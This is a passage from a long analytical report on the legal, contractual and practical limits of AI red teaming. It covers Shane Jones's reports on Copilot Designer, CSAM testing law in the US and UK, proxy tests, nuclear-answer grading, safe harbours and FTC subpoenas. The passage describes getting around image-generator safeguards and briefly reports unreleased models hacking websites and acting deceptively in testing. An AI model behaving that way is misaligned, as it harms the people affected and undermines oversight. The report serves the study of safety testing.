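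Later studies by the companies cover far more ordinary users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified 1.9 per cent of messages as about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 per cent as games and role-play. People were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so the first share amounts to roughly 340 million messages a week. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship*, published the same year, classified 2.9 per cent of conversations with Claude as emotional.

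These numbers are probably low as well. The ChatGPT study left out users who said they were under 18, users who had opted out of having their chats used for training, and deleted conversations. Someone who asks for help with a letter to a former partner may also be counted as wanting help with writing. Neither study covers apps whose main product is companionship.

The comparison suggests that testers and users have different concerns, with testers more focused on hatred and violence. But red teamers should not simply copy the mix of ordinary use. A rare request for help with a weapon deserves far more than its share of tests because the consequences are so much worse. Red teamers do need to cover each common subject, and the published labels don't show whether they have. In 2022, a reviewer would probably have marked a conversation about loneliness "Other", a label that Ganguli and colleagues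 found was common.

A missing subject also changes what a company can conclude from a clean result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for the evidence in a test that finds nothing. Suppose that one trial has a probability q₁ of producing a harmful answer if the model is too risky, and q₀ if its risk is acceptable. After n independent trials without a harmful answer, the odds that the model is too risky are multiplied by

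((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

If q₁ is 1 per cent and q₀ is half that, 520 clean trials reduce the odds by a factor of about 14. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts, so even a modest test can provide useful evidence. But if none of those prompts concerns a lonely user, both probabilities are zero for that subject and the formula gives 1, which means the company has learned nothing about the widower.

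### Shane Jones and the image generator

Someone who finds a failure still has to report it to a person who can fix it. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, spent three months trying to get the company to act on problems with Copilot Designer, an image generator built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. He described his efforts in a letter to Microsoft's board. Testing the product was not his assigned job, and he called his testing "personal red teaming".

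In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones (2024) says he found a way around some of DALL-E 3's safeguards in early December 2023. He reported it to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI himself, and he did. On 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend the model. He says his manager then told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted immediately and would send its reasons later. Jones deleted it, but says he never received the reasons.

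He tried other routes, writing in January 2024 to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general. In February he put a detailed post on an internal Microsoft forum, and it received over 70,000 views. He also met senior managers responsible for the product. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, and to the board, sending the board a link to more than 200 images he found concerning.

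Finding some of the failures took no daring. When Jones typed only "car accident", one of the pictures showed a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of the car. Five months earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged in its system card that harmless prompts could occasionally produce suggestive images, particularly of women. More testing would not have prevented this failure, because it was already known.

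Jones thought the reporting system was part of the trouble. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that went to five employees. Senders got no tracking number and no promised response time. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office didn't forward reports about the product to the people who ran it. If that is correct, an employee who overcame their hesitation and reported a problem could still fail to reach the team able to fix it.

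Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and appreciated Jones's work in testing its technology, as O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*. The company said it had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels". The statement O'Brien quotes did not address the deleted post. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had received Jones's letter and declined to say more.

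Microsoft changed the product within days. By 8 March, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), Copilot Designer was blocking several of the prompts that Jones had complained about, including "pro choice", and refusing to draw teenagers with assault rifles. It still produced violent car crashes and images of Disney characters. Neowin's *Microsoft has blocked the use of more text prompts* quoted a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that the company was "continuously monitoring, making adjustments and putting additional controls in place". The timing suggests that publicity prompted changes that three months of internal reports had not, although Microsoft may already have been working on some of them.

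Jones's experience offers little support for the propriety argument. He typed the prompts, kept the pictures and showed them to his superiors, so embarrassment evidently didn't stop him. His experience is better evidence of deference, since by his account he gave way only when the legal department demanded it. Colleagues who saw this might reasonably have decided to keep their own findings quiet, but they would have left no record like his letter to the board.

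## Why models can rarely be tested directly for child sexual abuse material

If any of the pictures that Shane Jones showed Microsoft's board had been child sexual abuse material (CSAM), keeping or sharing them could have been a crime. In many countries, laws against CSAM cover AI-generated images, even when the child shown does not exist.

The usual red-teaming routine doesn't work when the failure is an illegal image. A tester asks the model for the image, and if the model complies, the tester has made it. The written finding normally includes the model's answer, so the company also possesses the image. An engineer investigating the failure needs a copy, and the retest may produce another image. No image is made if the model refuses every time, but the tester can't know that it will before asking.

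Measuring how often an image generator fails is even harder than finding a single failure, because it means producing more illegal images. A team trying to tell whether a model fails on 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of requests for this material would expect 2,000 attempts to produce about 20 illegal images at the higher rate and 10 at the lower. Automating the prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the model under test still generates the images on somebody's computer.

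The UK Home Office's November 2025 *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says that developers were either legally barred from testing models directly or faced serious legal risk if they did. They therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or check that a fix had worked.

### US federal law

The federal child pornography statutes cover visual depictions of minors engaged in sexually explicit conduct. Their definition includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real minor, and innocent pictures of an identifiable child that have been altered to look sexual. *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) notes that federal law has long banned these altered or "morphed" images.

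Section 1466A of the federal criminal code, an obscenity statute, covers obscene images of minors, including drawings, even if no real child is involved. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case of a man convicted under this section for a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer. Federal law also punishes attempts, so a tester may be liable even if the model refuses.

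Online services must also report apparent child pornography, once they know of it, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse. Since 2024 they have also had to preserve the reported material for a year. These duties make sense for material that users upload, but a company that generated an image in its own test might have to report itself and preserve the evidence.

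The Constitution limits how far the government can punish people over wholly synthetic images. In 1969, in *Stanley v. Georgia*, the Supreme Court held that the government could not prosecute someone for having obscene material at home. In 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography that was not obscene and involved no real children.

A federal appeals court applied both precedents to AI in 2026. Prosecutors had accused Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make realistic sexual images of minors. Techlicious reports that he was charged with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with transferring one to a minor. On 25 August the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. According to LAW.co's summary, *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the court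 found section 1466A unconstitutional as applied to possession in Anderegg's home. The three judges were unanimous. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* notes that the holding concerns images that do not depict a particular child. One judge wrote separately that the courts would benefit from more Supreme Court guidance, as Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports.

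The ruling does little for red teamers. A company's office is not a home, and the ruling did not affect the charge of producing images, which a successful test would involve. The tester also can't be sure in advance that a generated face won't be a real person's. A freelance red teamer working at home in Wisconsin would come closest to the facts of the case, but she would still have produced the image, and she might be distributing it if she attached it to her report. The decision does not bind federal courts outside Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses* describes an Ohio man's case in which the trial court rejected a similar constitutional challenge to charges of receiving and possessing obscene AI images.

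Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that no federal law protects companies or researchers who check whether a model will produce CSAM, and that NCMEC is the only group with federal authorisation to handle the material.

### Text and images

The federal definition of child pornography covers only visual depictions, not written stories. Prosecutors can still bring obscenity charges over text, and occasionally do. Even so, an American company runs less legal risk testing whether a chatbot will write sexual stories about children than testing whether an image generator will produce sexual images of them.

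This may help explain why some companies say they do test. A spokesperson for Anthropic, whose models at the time mainly produced text, told Mithani that in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material. The company gave no details of its method.

Other countries treat text more strictly. Canada's Criminal Code includes some written material in its definition of child pornography. In Britain, possessing an item that contains advice on sexually abusing children is an offence, and a chatbot's answer saved in a test log could be such an item. Scotland's new version of the offence lets a defendant prove a legitimate reason for having the item, but a red teamer would probably not want to rely on convincing a court.

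If the law shapes testing as these differences suggest, companies will have tested chatbots more thoroughly than image and video generators. Research methods are also less developed for images than for text. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes fundamental gaps in safety assessment for anything other than text and calls the assessment of video generators broadly unexplored.

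### Evidence that the law prevents tests

Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the main study of the question in the United States, draws on 52 interviews held between June 2024 and February 2025. One of its main findings is that legal risk is hindering red teaming for CSAM at mainstream companies that build AI models.

Few of the people interviewed could have known this first-hand. Much of the research concerned schools, where pupils had used "nudify" apps on pictures of classmates. Only eight participants worked for online platforms, a group that includes AI companies, according to Pfefferkorn, who co-wrote the study. The researchers found most participants through existing contacts or public contact details, and could not get an interview with any firm that sells AI red teaming. The interviews ended almost a year before people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised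 images of children in early 2026, and practice may have changed since. The study is good evidence that people in the field see the law as an obstacle, but it does not measure how many tests companies have dropped.

Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, provides more specific evidence. David Rust-Smith, a senior engineer there, told Mithani that staff would do more red teaming themselves if they could, "but we don't, because there's so much uncertainty" about which parts of the work are legally risky. This comes unusually close to proving that legal limits prevent some tests, since Thorn has the expertise and a reason to run them, and its own engineer cites the law as the reason it doesn't do more. He describes uncertainty rather than a clear ban, so the law probably discourages some tests that would be legal. Mithani names no tester whom prosecutors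 have charged, so the risk alone seems to be enough to deter testing.

British officials gave a similar account. A minister told the House of Lords in November 2025 that AI developers and public safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy from testing", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that most companies had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods. Both were supporting a change in the law, so they had a reason to stress the problem, but companies would have had reason to object if the description were wrong.

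Several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site Civitai, committed in 2024 to principles from Thorn that include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Few discuss such work publicly, and Mithani suggests that they may fear legal consequences. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether a company runs these tests at all.

### The case for a US safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people who test in good faith. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow one for CSAM, so that companies can test their models without fear of prosecution. She told Mithani that red teamers are working "with one hand tied behind their backs" while people trying to misuse the models don't follow the same limits. Tens of millions of people use the major companies' products, so a weakness that only offenders have looked for could cause great harm.

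The executive branch could also act without Congress. The Department of Justice could publish a letter saying it will not prosecute red teaming, much as it announced in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime statute. A president could issue an executive order. Either would be quicker than legislation, but a later administration could withdraw it, as President Trump did with President Biden's order on AI. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn points out that this would not scale.

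The most serious objection is that offenders might pose as safety staff to get legal cover for making abuse images. Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. That would make the exemption harder to misuse, since an offender would need a company willing to vouch for the work. It would also exclude academics and campaigners who want to test a model without the developer's agreement, and they might be the most willing to publish results that embarrass the developer.

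Pfefferkorn has also met the political objection in Washington that safer red teaming would help big technology companies when they deserve punishment. This seems to me a weak reason to leave a dangerous model untested.

A better reason to be cautious about the benefits is that many AI abuse images come from openly available models, which people can modify and run on their own computers. Safer testing at a large company would do little to prevent those images.

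Some states have acted on their own. Arkansas, for example, exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM. A company that relied on this exemption could still be charged under federal law, which is stricter, so the exemption is of little use until Congress or the Justice Department provides a similar one.

In July 2026, U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (S.5057). It would ban federal agencies from buying or using image and video models that fall short of federal standards on CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would begin work on performance benchmarks within 90 days and set up a voluntary test programme for vendors within 180 days. The bill promotes testing but contains no exemption from criminal law for the people who run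 the tests, so a vendor that joined the programme would face the same legal risks as before.

S.5057 might create a new risk for some firms that sell software for red teaming. The bill would prohibit products designed and promoted mainly for getting around a model's safeguards against child pornography, with no exception for tools sold to red teamers. It would also let a developer sue for damages, including a fixed award of $50,000, if someone defeated its safeguards. A court could reduce the damages if the seller had no reason to know that the product broke the law, but a firm selling software to test these particular safeguards would find that difficult to argue.

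The bill went to the Senate's homeland security committee on the day Warner introduced it, according to FastDemocracy's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Another bill, from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim, would protect companies that follow guidelines on removing CSAM from training data and act in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. That could make cleaning the data safer, but trying to make a finished model fail carries separate legal risks.

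### The UK testing defence

Britain has passed a law that could allow direct testing. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, lets the Secretary of State create a "technology testing defence" by regulation. The defence would protect authorised people from prosecution while they check whether a system can produce prohibited material, or whether somebody has adapted it to do so.

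The defence covers more than images of children. The Act's list of offences also includes possessing extreme pornography, creating fake intimate images of adults, publishing obscene articles (which can be text), and possessing advice on abusing children. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the government had widened an earlier version of the power so that testers could check for things like advice on grooming. An authorised body could therefore test a chatbot as well as an image generator.

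The Secretary of State would have to authorise each tester before they received this protection. The candidates named in the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and works to have them removed. Officials in government departments could also qualify, according to the Home Office memorandum. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations".

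The Act leaves the conditions to later decisions. Ministers can attach requirements to an authorisation, change or withdraw it, charge fees to recover their costs, and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. AISI says it will work with the Home Office and outside experts on safeguards that prevent leaks, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing. The conditions could affect how much developers test. If a developer needs fresh approval for every new version of a model, for example, it may test only the first.

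The power to make regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but the testing defence will not exist until ministers use that power. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft. In late November, the UK Parliament's page on the Act listed only one set of regulations under scrutiny, which concerned reports of intimate images. This suggests that developers still had no testing defence seven months after the Act passed, though it isn't conclusive because the page shows only current business.

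Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the change but said that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. The testing defence would permit authorised organisations to check whether models can produce this material, but a developer could avoid finding out by not applying for authorisation.

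A British authorisation would also not apply abroad. Staff in London might lawfully generate an image during a test, but if they sent it to engineers in California, both offices could be liable under US law. They could instead send a written description or a failure rate, but these are less useful to an engineer trying to find the cause. The two countries' laws may also diverge further. Gullon-Scott (2026) observes in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that the constitutional protection in the Anderegg case has no real counterpart in the UK. Someone in Wisconsin may therefore have a right to keep certain images at home that a British safety researcher would need a minister's permission to make.

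### Lawful substitutes and what they miss

Developers who can't test directly look for indirect evidence. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues at Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University set out 15 open research problems in protecting children from misuse of AI, from cleaning training data to checking safeguards after release. They label ten as evaluation problems. Safety researchers usually assume they can collect examples of a harm and provoke it on purpose, but they can't lawfully do either with child sexual abuse material.

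One substitute is to test the component concepts separately, which a tester can do without making anything illegal. Thorn reasons that a model that can depict children and can also depict nude adults can probably combine the two. If a model has both abilities, the developer knows there is a risk, but not how often the finished product would combine them or whether its filters would catch the result.

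The same reasoning suggests removing one of the components from the training data, but a preliminary result casts doubt on this remedy. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that her team had automatically filtered out about 94 per cent of the training data for a concept, such as images of children, and the model could still produce a combined concept, in this case a child wearing glasses.

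The filtering may be less thorough than the percentage makes it sound. If a training set contained ten million pictures of children, removing 94 per cent would leave 600,000. Kale and colleagues cite research finding that an image model needs a critical number of examples before it can combine concepts, so the number of pictures left may matter more than the share removed. The first open problem they list is the effect of partial cleaning, and they would like a formal guarantee, which nobody has yet, that a cleaned model cannot produce CSAM.

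Redmiles's experiment is also an example of a proxy test, in which researchers study a harmless concept in place of the illegal one. It shows that heavy filtering can fail, but not that a model filtered in the same way would produce abuse images, because children in glasses are common in ordinary photographs and some may have remained after filtering. A proxy test also can't test whether a company's refusals and filters against CSAM work, because a harmless request won't trigger them.

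Other methods avoid generating images. A team can switch off the image generator and test which requests get past the filter that screens them. But Kale and colleagues warn that red teamers' prompts may not resemble what offenders type, and there is no public benchmark to check a filter against. Even a request that gets past the filter might not produce an illegal image, so the test measures only the filter and not how the model itself would respond.

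Researchers might instead use interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, to look for signs that the model can combine the dangerous concepts. Kale and colleagues recommend developing such "image-free auditing", but say that nobody has explored this use. Other techniques try to recover a model's training data, which could reveal whether it learned from abuse images. Current versions prompt the model for the material, which would break US law.

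The last option is to work with an organisation that may lawfully hold CSAM. Thorn does this, and Rust-Smith told Mithani that when one of its models performs badly, the engineers have to wait for feedback from partners permitted to store and review the material. Developers normally make a change, test it and try again the same day, so the delay limits how much they can attempt. A partner's collection is also more useful for testing software that detects abuse images than for testing a generator, because it contains existing images and the developer wants to know what a new model could make.

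AISI and Thorn have jointly published a safety protocol for developers and for the sites that host models. It covers how developers can design models that are harder to misuse and how hosts can find and restrict dangerous ones, and it lists unsolved technical problems, such as reliably detecting CSAM in training data. AISI does not expect testing to be enough, even with the new legal power. Checks before release examine the model as the developer built it, but people who download it can retrain it on abuse images, and the developer may never see the resulting version.

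## Other laws, contracts and liabilities that restrict testing

CSAM is the extreme case, but testers face other legal restrictions. Some apply to the content a test produces, such as a fake nude of a real woman. Others apply to access. An outsider who tries to make a chatbot misbehave usually breaks the terms she accepted when she opened her account. A company that can legally test its own model may still decide not to, because anyone who sues the company later could use the results as evidence.

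### Sexual images of real adults

In England and Wales, it is an offence to create a fake intimate image of another adult without their consent, or to request one. Both offences took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Richard Nelson LLP's guide *Sharing images without consent*. Kangs Solicitors says a request is an offence even if nobody makes the image, so a red teamer might break the law even if the model refuses every time. It isn't clear that typing a prompt into an image generator counts as a request, since the offence may cover only requests made to other people. A manager who tells a tester to make a fake nude of a named actress is more clearly making a request.

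A defendant can argue that they had a reasonable excuse. Checking a safeguard may qualify, but the tester would have to persuade a court. Hanson extended the government's warning about CSAM tests to these images in November 2025, before the offences took effect. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since made companies criminally liable for any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority, as the law firm Wiggin explains in *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*. A senior manager who approved an unlawful test could therefore make the company a defendant.

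Consent can make it legal to test with images of adults, but never with images of children. A developer could pay adults to supply ordinary photographs of themselves and agree in writing to what testers may try to make from them, who will see the results and when the company will delete them. The agreement would need to be specific, because the request offence also covers asking for particular details that the person has not agreed to. Testers could then measure how often the product undresses the person in an uploaded photograph, which is a realistic test of the abuse that classmates and colleagues suffer.

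Tests with volunteers are a poor guide to how an image generator depicts celebrities, who are unlikely to volunteer. The generator may have learned a famous singer's face from its training data and be able to draw her from her name alone, which it could not do for the volunteers.

A beginners' guide from Indicator, a publication about online deception, recommends another substitute. It tells testers never to generate a non-consensual nude of an identifiable person, and to use synthetic images or pictures of objects to find out whether a tool can do it. An invented face avoids the problem of consent, but nobody can verify its age the way they could check a volunteer's passport. If the result looks like a child, CSAM law applies to the tester again.

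American federal law is looser. The Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish such images without consent, or threaten to, but not those who only create them. So an image that stays inside a company's test system carries less legal risk in the United States, although state laws vary.

### Nuclear secrets and the missing answer

When red teamers test a model on nuclear weapons, their main difficulty is judging its answers. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified it. The government interprets the Act as restricting this information from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out from public sources. In 1979 the government used this argument to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar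 material appeared elsewhere, so the courts never settled how broadly the restriction applies. If the government is right, a language model could produce restricted information, and a red team's log could contain some without anyone on the team knowing.

A tester who asks a model about a weapon component may get a fluent page of physics and not know whether it is a serious failure or complete nonsense. The people who could tell her have security clearances and are not allowed to share what they know. Even a one-word verdict would reveal something, because a tester who heard "wrong" often enough could work towards the right answer. Sending more probes adds nothing to coverage if she can't recognise a failure.

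Anthropic has dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA specialists began testing Claude models in a secure setting in 2024, so people who knew the correct answers could judge the model's. The NNSA also gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, classified at a level that allowed the company's technical staff to see it. The staff used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests.

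This arrangement lets a company act on secret knowledge without holding it. But it depends on the agency being willing and having time to help, and outsiders can't check the grading. A developer without such a partner can test whether its model refuses nuclear questions, but not how dangerous the model's answers are when it doesn't refuse.

### Terms of service, account bans and hacking law

An outsider who tests a commercial chatbot usually needs an account, which the company can close. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They found that the terms of popular systems prohibited much of the work researchers do to find flaws, including trying to get past a model's safeguards. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney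 had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often.

Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, the account of an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. He got no refunds and soon lost hundreds of dollars, and blocks on his credit cards and email addresses made it hard to start again. Midjourney also wrote in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

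A researcher banned over one test may lose an account that the rest of their work needs. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers adapting to this risk by concentrating much of their work on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax, and on Meta's Llama models, which they can download and run without an account. Some testers might also choose milder subjects, or study text instead of more provocative images. If so, what outsiders test depends partly on how strictly each company polices its users, and a strict company's product may look safer because fewer people have risked attacking it.

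The paper's evidence is informal and comes from conversations among its authors and their colleagues, who were campaigning for a change in policy. The paper also notes that its sample leaves out researchers who stayed away for fear of legal trouble. This probably makes the deterrent look weaker than it is.

Companies could also sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, allows civil claims against people who access a computer without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them against people who break technical locks on copyrighted works. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

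The legal threat may be weaker than researchers fear. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with permission to use a computer system does not break the hacking law merely by using it for an improper purpose. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from section 1201 for AI safety research, partly because it thought the obstacles came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms. This doesn't help a graduate student who can't afford to defend a lawsuit, even one she would win. The Justice Department's promise not to charge good-faith researchers covers work on security flaws, so a tester who checks whether a chatbot is racist may fall outside it.

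Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue good-faith testers who follow its disclosure rules. These rules typically require testers to report a flaw promptly and keep it confidential for a period such as 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend these testers' accounts and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake. The legal promise would give testers little protection if the company alone decided who was acting in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

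As with a CSAM exemption, people with bad intentions might pose as researchers. Courts can handle this fairly well in lawsuits, because they can look at what the person did and whether they reported it. Account bans are harder, because a company that sees someone asking about weapons has to decide immediately whether to ban them. The paper suggests letting universities or non-profits approve testers in advance, or giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. A company can't promise that a prosecutor will leave testers alone, so neither safe harbour would make it lawful to generate an illegal image.

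Some companies have changed their policies since the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some academic research on model safety after reading an early draft. Anthropic started paying outsiders who found new ways around its safeguards in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. These payments are useful, but they do little for someone studying how a chatbot treats lonely users. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) reported these changes but still concluded that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection. That conclusion rests on the 2024 review, which examined systems as old as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it is weak evidence about the same companies' policies today.

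Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not misusing other people's data. The code is voluntary, the chapter covers only models that pose systemic risk, and Meta refused to sign. Getting access can also be difficult. Feffer and colleagues, in a study published in 2026, received no reply to their requests to test closed models, and Indicator warns that people who test a tool without the developer's knowledge may lose access to it.

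### What a company risks by knowing

Managers may dislike bad news before a launch because it causes delay, and a company's lawyers may also worry that it will become evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot tells a customer that she can leave out the bracket that fixes a wardrobe to the wall, and the wardrobe falls on her son. If she sues in an American court, her lawyers can demand the shop's relevant documents through discovery, and they would certainly ask for the red team's findings. If a tester recorded the same advice in March and the shop launched the chatbot in April, the finding is good evidence that the shop knew about the problem. That could turn a claim of carelessness into one of recklessness, for which many states allow punitive damages, whereas the shop would have no such document if nobody had tested the chatbot's advice about wardrobes.

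Lawyers can withhold some records. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A company that wants this protection may have its lawyers commission the red team and receive the findings first. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the customer's lawyers could still ask a tester under oath what the chatbot said about the bracket.

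Ordinary testing before a launch is also unlikely to be protected from disclosure, because a company does it to improve the product whether or not it expects a lawsuit. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had directed the work, but the court thought the bank would have needed a similar report anyway.

Trying to keep privilege can make the tests less useful. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, investigators and others who deal with data breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), and found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations, share their conclusions with few people or avoid writing a report at all. If AI companies do the same, a red team may find the wardrobe failure, but the engineers who could fix it may never read a proper account of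 it. This is an inference from cybersecurity, where the legal incentives are much the same.

The opposing argument is that failing to test creates liability too. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field and said it had a duty to test its products. A shop that never checked its chatbot's advice about heavy furniture would struggle to argue that the accident was unforeseeable. The law is less settled on when a chatbot's answers count as a product, but an ordinary negligence claim doesn't depend on that.

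British law now gives some developers a more direct reason to test. Since 29 June, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence, punishable by up to three years in prison, to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images. The offence applies if a reasonable person would consider the tool made or supplied for that use, so it is aimed more at "nudify" apps than at general image generators. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making such images without consent, which would be difficult for a developer that had never checked whether its safeguards worked. The Act's further defences cover the prevention and investigation of crime, the intelligence services and Ofcom, but none is specific to private testers. Until ministers create the testing defence, a developer might need test results to defend itself against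 this charge but risk a different charge by producing them. The safest option is to test with consenting volunteers.

Which argument is stronger probably depends on what the company expects to do with the results. Good records help a company that fixes what it finds, because they show that it took care, but they harm one that would launch without fixing the problems. Fear of creating evidence is therefore likely to discourage tests most when the failures would be expensive to fix. Correcting a wrong refund period takes a few minutes, but the maker of a companion app whose users become too attached to it may have to change the feature that earns its money.

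### The FTC's demands and the new auditors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is testing both arguments. On 14 October 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) reports that an agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, which are part of an investigation that began in the summer.

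In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Curi (2026) connects the FTC's investigation with incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in testing. Companies' own testing therefore revealed some of the conduct that drew the government's attention, a risk that a cautious lawyer would warn about. A company that tests more also has more to hand over to investigators. Curi reports that Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

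Other parts of the investigation make it look risky for a company not to know how its product behaves. The FTC expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual advertising claims before making them, so a company that advertises its chatbot as safe without testing it is legally exposed. On the day of the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users about its chatbot's safety. The FTC has also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies, which limits what a company can gain by writing less down.

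The FTC had already asked about testing in September 2025, when it ordered seven chatbot companies, including Snap, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure, test and monitor their products' effects on children and teenagers, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. A company that had never tested for such effects would have had to admit it to the agency. It is too early to tell whether the 2026 demands have led companies to test more, test less or only consult their lawyers sooner.

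Outside auditors could reduce a company's control over what it knows. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, they are to announce a timetable for technical safety controls and form internal teams to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

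A company that shares confidential legal advice with an outsider, such as an auditor, usually loses the privilege over it, although a federal appeals court held in 2010 that Dow Chemical had not lost work-product protection by giving material to its independent auditor, Deloitte. Lawyers may therefore prefer to give auditors summaries, but an excluded probe is hard to spot from a summary of completed tests. Auditors have a much better chance of finding it if they can compare the original test plan with the log and ask the testers why an item disappeared.

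## How protecting testers limits what they test

A planned test may also go unrun because the employer wanted to protect the tester from distressing material. Companies limit testers' exposure by letting them refuse subjects, shortening their sessions or blurring their screens, and any of these measures can reduce coverage. How much that matters depends on how badly the work affects testers and how well they test without protection, and researchers have measured very little of either.

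### Inventing the harm

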